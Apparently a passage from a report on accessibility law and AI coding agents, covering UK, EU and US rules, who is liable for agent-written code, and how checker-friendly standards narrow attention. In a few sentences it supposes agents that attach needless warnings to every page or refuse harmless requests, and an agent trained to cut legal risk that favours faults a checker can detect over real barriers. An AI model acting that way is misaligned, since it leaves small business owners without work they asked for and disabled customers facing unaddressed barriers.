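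What the law requires depends on the place and the type of organisation. Clarke and Mehrnezhad summarise the British and European rules, which appear here with the American ones:

| Law | Who must comply | Technical standard for websites |
|---|---|---|
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Service providers | None, but they must make reasonable adjustments |
| UK public-sector regulations, 2018 | Public bodies | WCAG 2.1, level AA |
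| European Accessibility Act | Some private services, including online shops | Requirements comparable to those for public bodies |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title II | State and local governments | WCAG 2.1, level AA, under a rule from 2024 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, Title III | Businesses open to the public | None in federal regulations |

A British potter has duties under the Equality Act. If she also sells to customers in the European Union, the European Accessibility Act might not apply to her, because it exempts service businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers a shop that exists only online. Small shops whose owners publish an agent's work without review therefore have some of the least specific legal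 guidance.

Some laws also address open conflicts between requesters and end users. Chen and colleagues note that California's privacy law forbids companies from obtaining consent through dark patterns. Rules like this make it easier for an agent to object to a request for a deceptive page, because it can cite a legal risk instead of its own moral opinion.

### Who answers for code that an agent wrote?

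Accessibility laws generally put the duty on whoever provides the service. The potter is therefore responsible for her shop's site, even though an agent wrote the div and she had no way to recognise the fault. Whether she could recover any losses from the agent's developer would depend mainly on her contract and local law.

Park describes a similar split in companies that use AI for decisions, where the model's developer sets the limits of its recommendations but managers remain accountable for them. The potter is in a weaker position than most managers because she has no legal or technical staff to tell her what responsibilities she has taken on.

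This is another argument for warning her about the pale captions. An agent that complies silently leaves her with a legal risk she doesn't know about. But warnings can serve the developer more than the potter. Once the agent has told her, she can no longer say she didn't know, and the developer can say it did its part. A developer that cared only about its own liability might attach a warning to every page, and requesters would soon stop reading the warnings.

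If developers shared the liability, they would have a reason to build accessible pages by default, but they might also refuse harmless requests or stop serving small businesses whose sites they can't supervise. A narrower rule could hold a developer responsible for faults its agent introduced without being told to, such as the nameless button, and the potter for choices she made after a clear warning.

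### How a legal standard can narrow attention

A written standard makes the law easier to enforce, but it also draws attention to whatever is easiest to prove. A customer, lawyer or regulator can run a free checker on a thousand shops in an afternoon, but proving that blind customers can't find the delivery charges requires watching them try. A shop owner who mainly wants to avoid complaints will therefore start with the problems the checker reports.

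A law that requires level AA covers both the pale captions and the clickable div, but only the captions are on that list, so only they are likely to attract a complaint from someone who has never tried to use the shop. An agent trained to reduce legal risk would learn to prioritize the captions over the div.

Full compliance with WCAG wouldn't prevent every accessibility problem, since half of the problems in Power and colleagues' study of blind people had no clearly relevant criterion. The Equality Act's general duty can cover some of these problems because it depends on whether disabled people face a disadvantage and what adjustments would be reasonable. But a coding agent can't run a test for "reasonable adjustments" before it publishes a page.

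Gorla sees a related risk that accessibility Skills can convince a team it no longer needs accessibility experts. Splitting enforcement between regulators can also leave gaps. Clarke and Mehrnezhad point out that different bodies enforce privacy and accessibility law in Britain, so neither is responsible for the whole problem when a cookie notice has no "Reject" button and doesn't work with a screen reader.
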